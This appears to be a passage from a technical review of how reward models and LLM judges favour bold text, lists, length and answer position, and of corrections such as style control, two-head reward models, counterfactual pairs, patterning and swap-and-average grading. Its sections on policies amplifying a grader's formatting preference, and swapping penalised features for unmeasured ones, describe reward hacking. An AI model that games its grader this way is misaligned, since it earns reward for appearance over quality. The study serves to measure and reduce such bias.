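Zhang and colleagues counted how often preferred and rejected answers contained each kind of markup in three datasets. Their LMSYS-Arena data contain 49,865 pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users voted on. Their 169,927 pairs from AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, match answers from 258 models against those of a GPT-4 model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Their 61,135 pairs from UltraFeedback, a training dataset, contain answers from several models that GPT-4 scored. Each cell in the table gives the figure for preferred answers, then for rejected ones.

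| Feature | LMSYS-Arena (human votes) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7.61% / 4.54% | 42.76% / 16.78% | 3.15% / 2.62% |
| Lists | 38.84% / 31.67% | 61.73% / 49.96% | 34.52% / 27.88% |
| Emoji | 0.73% / 0.62% | 1.99% / 1.40% | 1.08% / 1.00% |
| Links | 1.20% / 1.08% | 1.58% / 1.32% | 3.17% / 2.32% |
| Average length in words | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 |

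Bold, lists, emoji and links are all more common in the preferred answers, whether people or GPT-4 did the judging. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both favour bold and lists, GPT-4 usually more strongly, and that only GPT-4 favours emoji and links.

To compare these counts with the win rates from matched pairs, let $p$ be the share of preferred answers with a feature, $q$ the share of rejected answers with it, and $o$ the share of pairs in which both answers have it. In the pairs where only one answer has the feature, that answer wins at a rate of

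$$\frac{p - o}{p + q - 2o}.$$

We can't calculate $o$ from the counts, but if $p$ is larger than $q$, the rate is lowest when $o$ is as small as possible. For bold in the human votes, $o$ could be zero, so the bold answer won at least 7.61/(7.61 + 4.54) = 63% of the time. The minimum for bold is 72% in AlpacaEval and 55% in UltraFeedback. For lists, the minimum is 55% in the human votes, 57% in AlpacaEval and 55% in UltraFeedback.

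So the claim that GPT-4 has the stronger preference rests mainly on bold text in AlpacaEval. The emoji counts don't clearly separate GPT-4 from people either. Emoji were 18% more common in the answers that people preferred, compared with 42% in AlpacaEval and 8% in UltraFeedback. They were also rare in the human data, appearing in only about 360 preferred and 310 rejected answers.

Even the large gap for bold in AlpacaEval has another possible explanation, because the same GPT-4 model wrote one answer in every pair. If this model used bold in 51% of its answers, its opponents used it in 8%, and it won 80% of the comparisons on content alone, bold would appear in about 43% of preferred answers and 17% of rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues found these same rates, yet the judge in this example ignores bold. Their matched pairs are much better evidence that GPT-4 favours bold.

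Five models near the top of AlpacaEval used bold in 54% to 96% of their answers, compared with an average of about 30% across all answers in the AlpacaEval data. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that such models exploit the judge's preference for formatting. That may be true, but developers who are good at training models may also train them to format more, so the high ranks may come from better answers.

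### Does asking for specific criteria help?

GPT-4's labels are much less strongly associated with bold text in UltraFeedback than in AlpacaEval. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judging instructions explain the difference. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored each answer on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average won. For the other datasets, judges were asked for a general preference.

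This is plausible, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it. UltraFeedback has few answers with bold and no fixed opponent. Its preferred answers contain lists 24% more often than its rejected ones, almost the same difference as in the other two datasets. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback without correction, it chose the bold version in 89% of matched pairs and the list version in 92.5%.

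Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, give some experimental support for separate criteria. They collected answers with deliberate flaws and found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring several dimensions separately significantly improved the LLM judges' evaluations, particularly on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve the crowd workers'. However, the flaws didn't include needless markup. A direct test would give one judge the same matched pairs twice, once with a general instruction and once with specific criteria.

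### Adding style to the rating formula

*Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, tries to separate the effects of style and content on votes without editing any answers. LMSYS wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Its method, style control, adds measured style features to the Bradley-Terry model that turns votes into ratings.

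The formula is the same as for reward models, but with a strength $\theta$ for each model in place of a reward for each answer. With style control, the probability that the left-hand model $a$ beats the right-hand model $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + \gamma_1 z_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 z_{\text{lists}} + \gamma_3 z_{\text{headings}} + \gamma_4 z_{\text{bold}}\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

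Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and the matching $\gamma$ is the weight that voters appear to give it. A fitting procedure chooses all the strengths and weights together so that the recorded votes are as probable as possible. For a feature with value $f_a$ in one answer and $f_b$ in the other,

$$z = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_a - f_b}{f_a + f_b}\right).$$

Dividing the difference by the sum makes it relative. Before normalisation, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Normalisation then puts the features on a common scale so that their weights are comparable. The division works less well for markup, because any positive count against zero gives 1, so one bold phrase against none has the same value as fifty against none.

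LMSYS fitted the formula with both kinds of feature and with each kind alone.

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When two models are equally strong, a lead of one normalised unit in length raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. A lead of one unit in all three markdown features raises it only to 52%. LMSYS concludes that length is the dominant style factor and that markdown has second-order effects.

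The three markdown weights add up to 0.074 when the formula includes length and 0.211 when it doesn't. Longer answers usually have more markup, so the markdown terms pick up much of the effect of length when the formula omits it. Length must also affect the pattern counts above, where the preferred answers are 13% to 36% longer than the rejected ones. Much of the apparent preference for lists in those counts could be a preference for longer answers.

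### What happened to the rankings

The table shows how five models' overall ranks changed with each set of features.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

On prompts that LMSYS classified as hard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to 1st and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th. Some of these changes look larger in rank than in rating, because several models had nearly equal ratings and shared a place. LMSYS also describes Llama 3.1-405B as rising substantially, but its overall rank stayed the same and it rose only one place on hard prompts.

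Zhang and colleagues got a similar result for Claude by changing the grader instead. They ranked eight models with an ordinary reward model, then with one they had trained to ignore bold text and lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 3rd to 1st, while Llama 3-70B fell from 2nd to 5th.

LMSYS reports ranks, not ratings, but its weights are enough to work through an example with a hypothetical model. On the standard Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so one unit in the argument of $\sigma$ equals 400/ln 10 ≈ 174 points. Suppose a model is rated 1,270, a rival with average style is rated 1,250, and the first model leads its opponents by one unit on every style feature.

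- Its advantage from style is 0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.323, or 56 points.
- Its adjusted rating is 1,270 − 56 = 1,214, which is 36 points below the rival's.
- Its predicted win rate against the rival falls from 53% with their usual styles to 45% with equal styles.

Length accounts for 43 of the 56 points and markdown for 13. If the model's answers had more markdown but only average length, it would have an adjusted rating of 1,257 and stay ahead. But it would lose 37 points and fall behind with the weights from the markdown-only formula. The choice of features can therefore change which model ranks higher.

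### How the Arena uses style control now

The site, now called Arena, still uses this method. Its *FAQ* lists, as one reason for choosing Bradley-Terry, that it is easy to add features, "which we use for style control". In *Text style control is out of sync*, a user called andreferretti reported that the site's public dataset lacked Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 2026 model, and a maintainer updated the dataset. Arena was therefore still publishing a style-controlled text ranking in 2026.

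Arena doesn't apply style control by default on every leaderboard. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard has defaulted to ordinary Bradley-Terry since August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on chat. The wording implies that style control was already the default for chat.

The same formula can also correct for answer order. In March 2026, the Arena began to turn some one-to-one chats into comparisons between two models, and it found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. In May it added a term to correct for this advantage. Another new term corrects for the advantage a model has when its developer also made the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation.

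The formula can also be applied to votes from an LLM judge. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval fits a similar regression to GPT-4's verdicts and predicts what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. Weights fitted to an LLM judge's votes describe that judge's preferences and can differ from the weights LMSYS found for people.

### When better answers also have more markup

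The style-control formula gives each model its own strength, which accounts for the model's fixed habits. This partly prevents style control from taking away points that stronger models have earned, even if they format more. The style weights come mostly from variation around those habits, such as when a model writes a longer answer than usual. If those answers are also better than usual, style control can still take away earned points.

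Suppose that a model's average strength is $\theta$ and its average style is $\bar z$. Voters add $\gamma$ for each unit of style because of its appearance alone, and each extra unit also comes with an amount $\delta$ of real quality. The appeal of an answer with style $z$ is then

$$\theta + \delta(z - \bar z) + \gamma z = (\theta - \delta \bar z) + (\gamma + \delta) z.$$

The regression therefore estimates a style weight of $\gamma + \delta$ and a strength of $\theta - \delta \bar z$. If $\delta$ is positive, models with an elaborate style lose credit for real quality. If 0.149 of the 0.249 weight for length reflected better content, the adjusted rating of the model in the example would be 26 points too low. If $\delta$ is negative, perhaps because models add lists when their answers have little content, the adjusted rating stays too high because some of the bias remains.

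LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that $\delta$ can be positive, for example when reasoning step by step makes an answer both longer and better. Refusals are another likely case. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined battles between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests. A refusal is usually short and plain, and a voter may reject it only because it doesn't help. Without a term for refusals, the regression attributes part of that loss to brevity and restores some of the points Claude lost for a fault that users care about.

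Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard, which ranks models by votes that people cast during their normal chats. The ranking formula controls for length, the number of markdown elements and loading time. Users favoured longer answers, richer formatting and slower loading. Hardly anybody wants to wait, so loading time is probably a proxy for something else. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a delay with careful thought, and it concedes that unmeasured factors could explain all three associations. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd to 7th, which would be a mistake if its slower answers were better.

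Scale AI also reports a result closer to a natural experiment on markdown. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned text without markdown through their APIs, and Scale AI showed it to users unchanged. The markdown was missing largely because of a quirk of the API, so its absence is a poor guide to the quality of the answers. Controlling for markdown alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th and raised o4-mini's score, though it stayed 12th. This is fairly good evidence that both models lost votes because of their plain formatting. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimated effect of markdown can include some of the effect of length when length isn't also controlled for. With all three controls, o3 was 9th again.

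Style control corrects only for the features it includes. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended it to the number of emoji and to five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. They warn that a positive tone may itself go with better answers, so the new terms have the same weakness as the old ones.

### The Llama 4 Maverick entry

In April 2025, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental appeared on the Arena leaderboard. It differed from the Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had released to the public. The Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Arena released more than 2,000 battle results for public review, added the public version of the model to the site and changed its policies.

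The Arena also said that, according to its early analysis, style and tone were an important factor in the result, and it cited the style-controlled ranking as evidence. This partly supports the view that formatting won votes for the experimental model. But style control covers length as well as markdown, and tone is separate from both, so the statement doesn't establish how much the markdown contributed by itself. The evidence more firmly supports the conclusion that a rank earned by a version tuned for voters doesn't carry over to the version people can download. Researchers could narrow down the cause by comparing the two versions' ratings while controlling for length alone, for markdown alone and for both, though the problems above would still apply.

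Voters' tastes can influence which models appear even when developers don't deliberately tune for those tastes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels, get the results privately and withdraw a model. A developer who tries several versions and releases the most popular one will favour whatever voters like, including markup.

### Why style control cannot serve as a reward

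Style control corrects comparisons between models, but training needs a score for each answer. During training, the grader has to distinguish between several answers that one policy wrote to the same prompt. Because the answers share the same model strength, $\theta_a - \theta_b$ is zero and only the style terms remain. The formula then predicts that the longer answer with more markup will win, which is the preference the developer wanted to remove.

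A developer could instead keep an ordinary reward model and subtract a penalty for each style feature. The Arena's weights would be unsuitable because they were fitted to human votes. FsfairX, for example, nearly always scored the version with emoji lower in Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, so penalising emoji would worsen its bias. Weights fitted to the reward model itself would avoid that mistake, but a single average weight for lists would still penalise a list that the user had requested.

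Training also changes the answers that the weights are applied to. On a leaderboard, the answers already exist when someone fits the regression. During training, the policy keeps adapting to its reward, so it can replace a feature that lowers its score, such as bold text, with one that the formula leaves out, such as capital letters.

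## Training experiments that add or remove presentation bias

Matched pairs measure a reward model's preference for formatting, but they don't show where the preference came from or how far a policy will exploit it. To study both questions, researchers change the preference data in a known way, train a reward model on it, and train a policy on that reward model's scores.

### Adding a preference on purpose

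Zhang and colleagues removed every answer pair from UltraFeedback in which an answer contained bold text or a list. They then added a few pairs, each made of the same answer with and without formatting, and always marked the formatted version as the winner. The table shows how often the resulting reward models, all based on Llama 3 8B, chose the formatted version in matched pairs.

| Extra pairs as a share of the data | Bold win rate after adding bold pairs | List win rate after adding list pairs |
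|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletion, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. For lists, most of the effect came from the first 0.14%, which is at most about 100 pairs.

A few hundred extra pairs are enough to bias a reward model toward formatting because the answers in each pair differ only in formatting, so training can reduce the loss only by raising the formatted answer's score relative to the plain one's. In an ordinary pair, the answers differ in many ways, and changing how any of these differences affects the score can reduce the loss. No other pair in the data contained the formatting, so training on the other pairs did not counteract the bias. Zhang and colleagues also made the test pairs in the same way as the extra pairs, so the test comparisons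 were almost the same as those in training. A few hundred pairs might have less effect in ordinary data, where formatted answers sometimes lose.

Zhang and colleagues take the 57.5% in the top row as a sign that a preference for bold remains even when the training data contain no bold text. This evidence is weak because, with 200 test pairs, 57.5% is barely outside the range expected from an unbiased model, and another reward model they trained after the same kind of deletion chose bold 49% of the time.

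A reward model can also acquire a strong preference even when no one deliberately adds one, as the model trained on unfiltered UltraFeedback did. The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain how a mild preference in the data becomes nearly uniform in the model. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. If a reward model attributes all of this preference to the list, it adds ln(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 to the score of every answer with a list, so the list version wins 100% of matched pairs.

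### What the policy does with it

Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models in four ways:

- Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.
- Offline DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy on a fixed set of answer pairs. The starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair.
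- Iterative DPO works in rounds. Each round makes new pairs from the latest policy's answers.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The policy keeps writing new answers throughout training.

The last three started from a version of Llama 3 8B that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, and that hardly ever used bold. The reward model favored both bold and lists because of extra pairs that made up 0.7% and 1.4% of its data. The table also gives each policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

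| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that online methods, which keep sampling from the current policy, amplify the bias more than offline DPO does. The results for bold text clearly support this, but the results for lists support it only for iterative DPO, since PPO finished just two points above offline DPO.

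Best-of-n had a milder effect. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the public chat version of Llama 3 8B, whose answers are already heavily formatted. As n grew, the share of chosen answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

### Why new samples matter

Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the policy already writes. If a policy uses bold in a share $p$ of its answers, the share of prompts with at least one bold answer among $n$ samples is at most

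$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

At the starting rate of 0.37%, the chance that at least one of five samples contains bold is 1.8%, so even a reward model that always picked bold could not raise the rate above 1.8%.

Offline DPO also has few bold answers to learn from. If the training prompts produced bold answers at that rate too, the reward model had a bold answer to prefer for at most about 1,100 of the 60,000 prompts. Iterative DPO used the same prompts in three rounds of 20,000. By the same estimate, at most about 370 prompts in the first round had a bold answer among their five samples. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy after that round was about as biased as the offline DPO policy, which used bold in 4.2% of its answers. At that rate, up to about 3,900 prompts (19%) in the next round could have a bold sample. The reward model therefore has many more chances to favor bold in each round than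 in the one before.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model also affects how far a policy goes. In the standard formulation, training maximises the average reward minus $\eta$ times a measure of the distance between the policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_0$. The best possible policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\eta}.$$

If bold adds $b$ to an answer's reward and changes nothing else, the odds that the policy uses bold are multiplied by $e^{b/\eta}$. Zhang and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.1 for DPO. With that setting, $b = 0.5$ would multiply the odds by $e^5 \approx 148$ and raise bold from 0.37% of answers to 36%. A bonus that looks small next to reward differences from content can therefore make the policy use bold much more often.

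In iterative DPO, the latest policy also became the new reference model after each round, so the penalty never measured the total drift. In theory, three rounds would multiply the odds of using bold by $e^{15}$, and the policy would use it almost every time. The policy reached only 27%, but the moving reference probably contributed to the amplification, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of new samples. PPO began with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, a tenth of the DPO value, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm either.

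The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes both sides of this trade-off. DPO trains on fixed pairs, which don't change as the policy's behaviour changes. Reinforcement learning adapts to those changes, but it moves the policy towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where its scores are extrapolations.

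### Drift without a measured bias

Training can amplify formatting bias even when none was deliberately injected. Zhang and colleagues compare their policies with two that other teams trained from the same starting model, using reward models that nobody had deliberately biased. One, trained with iterative DPO, used bold in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. The other, trained with PPO, used bold in only 7.9% but lists in 57.4%. The reward model and the training settings evidently matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

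Training with a reward model can make lists more common even when the reward model doesn't prefer them in matched pairs. Zhang and colleagues also applied offline DPO to the chat version of Llama 3 8B with four reward models, including the one whose list win rate was 51%. All four resulting policies used more bold and more lists than before. One explanation is that Llama's answers with lists are also longer or more thorough, and the reward model scores them higher for that, so some of the drift may reflect better answers. Either way, a developer who has tested a reward model with matched pairs still needs to count the markup in the policy's answers during training.

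The AlpacaEval scores don't show how much the answers improved. Iterative DPO more than tripled the win rate, but the judge was GPT-4, which strongly favours bold text, and the scores are corrected only for length. Results on mathematics and coding tests barely changed. This doesn't show that the gain came only from presentation, since training on general chat prompts doesn't necessarily improve a model's mathematics.

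The policies in these experiments all learned from trained reward models that output a number, so the results don't show how much formatting a policy would add if an LLM judge or a rubric grader supplied the reward. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one policy, each with a different grader of this kind, and comparing their answers. The two graders would need to be about equally accurate but differ in their preference for lists.

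### Giving formatting its own output

To remove a preference from a reward model, Zhang and colleagues adapted a design that other researchers had built to separate length from quality. The network has two outputs, or heads. One head, $r^A$, should represent an answer's quality, and the other, $r^D$, should represent its formatting. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer wins. For a preferred answer $a^w$ and a rejected answer $a^l$, the ranking loss is

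$$-\log \sigma\big(r^A(a^w) + r^D(a^w) - r^A(a^l) - r^D(a^l)\big).$$

This loss alone gives the network no reason to divide the work in the intended way. A second loss therefore uses a count $c$ of the bold words or list items in each answer, and the correlation $\rho$ between that count and each head's scores over a batch of answers:

$$|\rho(r^A, c)| - \rho(r^D, c).$$

Minimising this loss pushes the quality head's correlation with formatting towards zero and the format head's correlation towards 1. A weight, $\lambda$, sets how much it counts.

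Suppose an answer's content merits a reward of 1.2 and a preference for bold in the training data adds 0.5. An ordinary reward model learns to give the bold version 1.7. The two-head model can fit the data equally well with 1.2 from the quality head and 0.5 from the format head. The developer discards the format head after training, so the answer scores 1.2 with or without bold.

The paper is inconsistent about which head to keep. It defines $r^A$ as the quality head but then describes the evaluation as using only $r^D$. This is almost certainly an error, because training makes $r^D$ increase with the amount of formatting. Using it as the reward should therefore strengthen the preference for bold, but the published results show a weaker preference.

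Bold text is rare, which makes its correlation with the score hard to compute during training. If 2% of answers contain bold and the software computes the correlation over batches of 16 answers, 72% of batches contain no bold and the correlation is undefined. In most of the others, it depends on a single answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs by whether they contained the formatting, so that formatted answers appeared together, and skipped the correlation loss for batches without any.

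In the table, accuracy is the mean of the four RewardBench category scores, calculated after Zhang and colleagues removed test pairs in which only one answer had bold or list formatting.

| Training method | Bold win rate | List win rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Two heads for bold, ordinary batches, λ = 0.1 | 56% | – | 76.1% |
| Two heads for bold, reordered, λ = 0.1 | 54.5% | – | 85.6% |
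| Two heads for lists, ordinary batches, λ = 0.1 | – | 57% | 85.5% |
| Two heads for lists, reordered, λ = 0.1 | – | 54% | 86.1% |
| Two heads for both, reordered, λ = 0.2 | 50.5% | 53% | 85.7% |
| Deleting all pairs with formatting | 49% | 52.5% | 78.4% |

The correction for bold lowered accuracy by more than eight points without reordering, but with reordering, accuracy was slightly higher than with no correction. Lists are about 20 times as common as bold in these data, and the correction for lists worked well even in ordinary batches at the lower weight.

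Deleting the formatted pairs also removed the preference, but it cut the data by 57%, and accuracy fell by six points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller dataset, which is plausible, but a reward model trained without lists might also be worse at judging them. Deleting a random 57% of the pairs instead would show which explanation is right.

Forcing the correlation to zero could also remove credit that formatted answers deserve. If answers with lists have better content on average, the quality head can reach zero correlation only by undervaluing them, and the plain version would then tend to win in matched pairs. The list version instead won 53% to 57% of the time, so there is no sign of undervaluing in these results.

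The two-head model looks like the best of these corrections for markup, but Zhang and colleagues used it only to rank existing chatbots, not to train a policy. Their results for the reward model with a 51% list win rate suggest that a policy trained with the two-head model would still drift somewhat. They also report only bold and list win rates after the correction, so a preference for headings or emoji could have grown unnoticed, as the preference for lists did in OffsetBias.

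### Adding pairs in which formatting loses

Zhang and colleagues' method of adding training pairs also makes a reward model value formatting less if the formatted version is always the loser. Bharadwaj and colleagues use this idea, which they call counterfactual data augmentation, to reduce bias toward length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They have a language model rewrite answers to have more of one feature, label the rewritten versions as the losers, and train the reward model further on these pairs.

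The extra training reduced the reward models' average disagreement with the human majority across the five features from 39.4% to 32.5%. It also reduced the gap between how often the reward models and people chose the rewritten version from 20.5 to 10 points, with little or no loss of performance on RewardBench. The exception was lists, where the reward models already agreed with people fairly well and the extra training increased disagreement.

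The labels help to explain this. If lists win in a share $h$ of the extra pairs, and those pairs differ in nothing else, the Bradley-Terry loss on them is lowest when the premium for lists is

$$\ln\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

With $h = 0$, the loss on the extra pairs has no lowest point, so they keep pushing the premium down until the rest of the data or the end of training stops it. That is reasonable for vagueness, which few people want, but readers often want lists. With $h = 0.5$, the pairs push the premium towards zero, and with $h = 0.6$ they push it towards 0.41, which would suit a developer whose readers choose the list in 60% of otherwise equal pairs. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Moya and colleagues that, in a simplified model, adding tied pairs reduces reliance on irrelevant features without harming what the model learns about relevant ones.

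### Changing how much each pair counts

Wang and colleagues keep the existing training pairs but weight them differently. Their method, patterning, starts from an ordinary reward model and samples many slightly altered versions that still fit the training data well. If the versions that do better on a certain pair tend to do worse on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, that pair probably encourages style bias and should get less weight.

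The measure of this relationship is called a susceptibility. For a training pair $z$ and a benchmark loss $\phi$, it is

$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\phi,\ \ell_z - L\big),$$

where $\ell_z$ is the loss on that pair, $L$ is the average training loss, and the covariance runs over the sampled networks. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would increase the benchmark loss. The researchers then specify the change they want, which is a higher loss on the easy comparisons and a lower one on the normal and hard comparisons. A matrix calculation finds the smallest set of weight changes that should produce it, and they train a new reward model with those weights. About 5% of the pairs get a negative weight, which the method handles by swapping the winner and the loser.

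As the earlier RM-Bench table shows, the method raised hard accuracy by 14 points for a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. It lowered the model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, by 1.4 points. The method seems to have acted mainly on length. The new weights tended to fall as the winning answer exceeded the losing one by more words (correlation −0.23). The correlation with bullets was only −0.07, and it disappeared among pairs of nearly equal length. Wang and colleagues themselves doubt that the method does much to reduce bias from formatting itself.

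The results by domain fit this reading. Hard accuracy rose by 36 points in chat and 14 in mathematics, but by only 0.3 in code, where markdown barely changes an answer's length. The gap between easy and hard accuracy in code stayed at 44 points.

On requests that sound alarming but deserve an answer, the bias against length also reduced accuracy in the easy comparisons from 96% to 52%, because the correct answer in those comparisons is usually much longer than the refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer beat a short refusal. Patterning had reduced their average weight to 0.27. Setting those weights back to 1 shrank the drop from 44 points to 13 and preserved the gain on hard comparisons. A more detailed target, with separate goals for each domain, almost eliminated the drop, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points and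 raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by only 10 points.

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and each new target needs another full training run. The weights can be reused within a model family. Weights from the 9B model raised hard accuracy by 16 points for Gemma 2 2B and by 14 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains may also be smaller on other tests, since RM-Bench both defined the target and measured the result.

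For markdown itself, SteerRM, a 2026 method that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, may take less compute. It finds the internal features of a reward model that respond to markdown and suppresses them while the model scores an answer, with no retraining. In its main set-up, its best gain on the hard comparisons was 10.3 points, which came with a loss of 5.5 points on the easy ones.

### Training judges on both orders

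Position bias affects a policy differently from format bias because the policy controls the formatting of its answers, such as bold, but not their position in the judge's prompt. If the order is random, position bias adds noise to the reward but doesn't teach the policy any particular behavior. The noise still wastes training data, and several groups have tried to reduce it by training the judge.

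*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) trained open models to imitate GPT-4's scores for pairs of answers. To reduce position bias, it used swap augmentation, which adds a copy of each training example with the two answers and their scores exchanged. The label then no longer depends on position, so the judge has to use the content. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter judge on 5,000 test pairs.

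| Training | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same result in both orders | Inconsistent, favouring first | Inconsistent, favouring second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 examples | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| The same, with swapped copies | 76.5% | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| 3,500 examples, explanation before scores | 75.5% | 74.4% | 15.1% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 examples | 78.9% | 78.3% | 17.3% | 4.5% |

Adding copies of the training examples with the answers swapped improved consistency by 5.4 points, about as much as nearly tripling the number of examples, and required no new labels. Agreement with GPT-4 rose by only 0.6 points, compared with 3 points from the additional examples. Having the judge explain itself before scoring mostly changed the direction of its inconsistencies. Its bias towards the first answer fell from 13 points to 4.5, but its verdicts were inconsistent almost as often as before.

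Using a swapped copy also assumes that GPT-4 would have given the same scores in the other order. GPT-4's results changed with the order on 14% of the test pairs, so some of the copied labels must be wrong. The copies keep the new judge from learning GPT-4's preference for a position, but they can't correct the labels where that preference decided the winner.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards consistency directly. It uses reinforcement learning to train judges that reason before they decide, on 22,000 pairs built so that one answer is better. In the basic version, the judge earns a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. In the stricter version, the judge sees both orders of a pair in one batch and earns the reward only if it is right in both. The table shows results for judges based on Llama 3.1 8B, on a benchmark where a program or answer key can check whether answers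 are correct.

| Judge | Correct in a single order | Correct in both orders | Verdict changes with order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Trained on one random order per pair | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Trained on both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Trained on both orders, with the consistency reward | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Training on both answer orders gave almost the same results as training on one random order, probably because a random order already breaks the link between position and the right answer. The consistency reward cut verdict changes between orders by eight points. These changes were real order effects, because the judges always chose their most probable next word and so had little random variation.

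The reward mostly taught the judge to make the same choice in both orders, while its accuracy in a single order stayed at about 58%. The share of pairs that the judge got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, but the share that it got wrong in both also rose, by 3.3 points.

On JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 pairs, the consistency reward reduced verdict changes only from 27.7% to 26%. Without the reward, the judge was right on 63% of pairs in the original order and 51% after the swap. With it, accuracy was 52% in the original order and 65% after the swap. The judge's position bias seems to have reversed direction without getting weaker.

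Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train a judge that scores each answer separately, rewarding it when it gave the better answer the higher score. On the first benchmark, this 8B judge was right on 53.8% of pairs and gave equal scores on 9.4%. They conclude that it outperforms the pairwise judge, which was right in both orders on 43.9%. But this comparison counts every tie and every verdict that changed with the answer order as a failure. If each counts as half a success, the separate-scoring judge gets 58.5% and the pairwise judge 58.3%. On that benchmark, scoring the answers separately removed the order effect but didn't make the judge any better at finding the correct answer.

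## Grading in both orders and combining the results

Training a judge to be consistent requires access to its weights. Anyone who has only the finished judge can grade each pair in both orders and combine the two results, which is known as swap-and-average. It takes four steps:

1. Show the judge answer A first and answer B second, and record its verdict, its scores or its probability of choosing A.
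2. Swap the answers and grade them again in a fresh conversation, with the same judge, prompt and temperature.
3. Translate the second result back. A win for the first slot is now a win for B.
4. Combine the two results.

### Three ways to combine

The tester can average the two scores or probabilities, average the two log-odds, or apply the tie rule, which keeps a verdict only if it is the same in both orders and otherwise records a tie.

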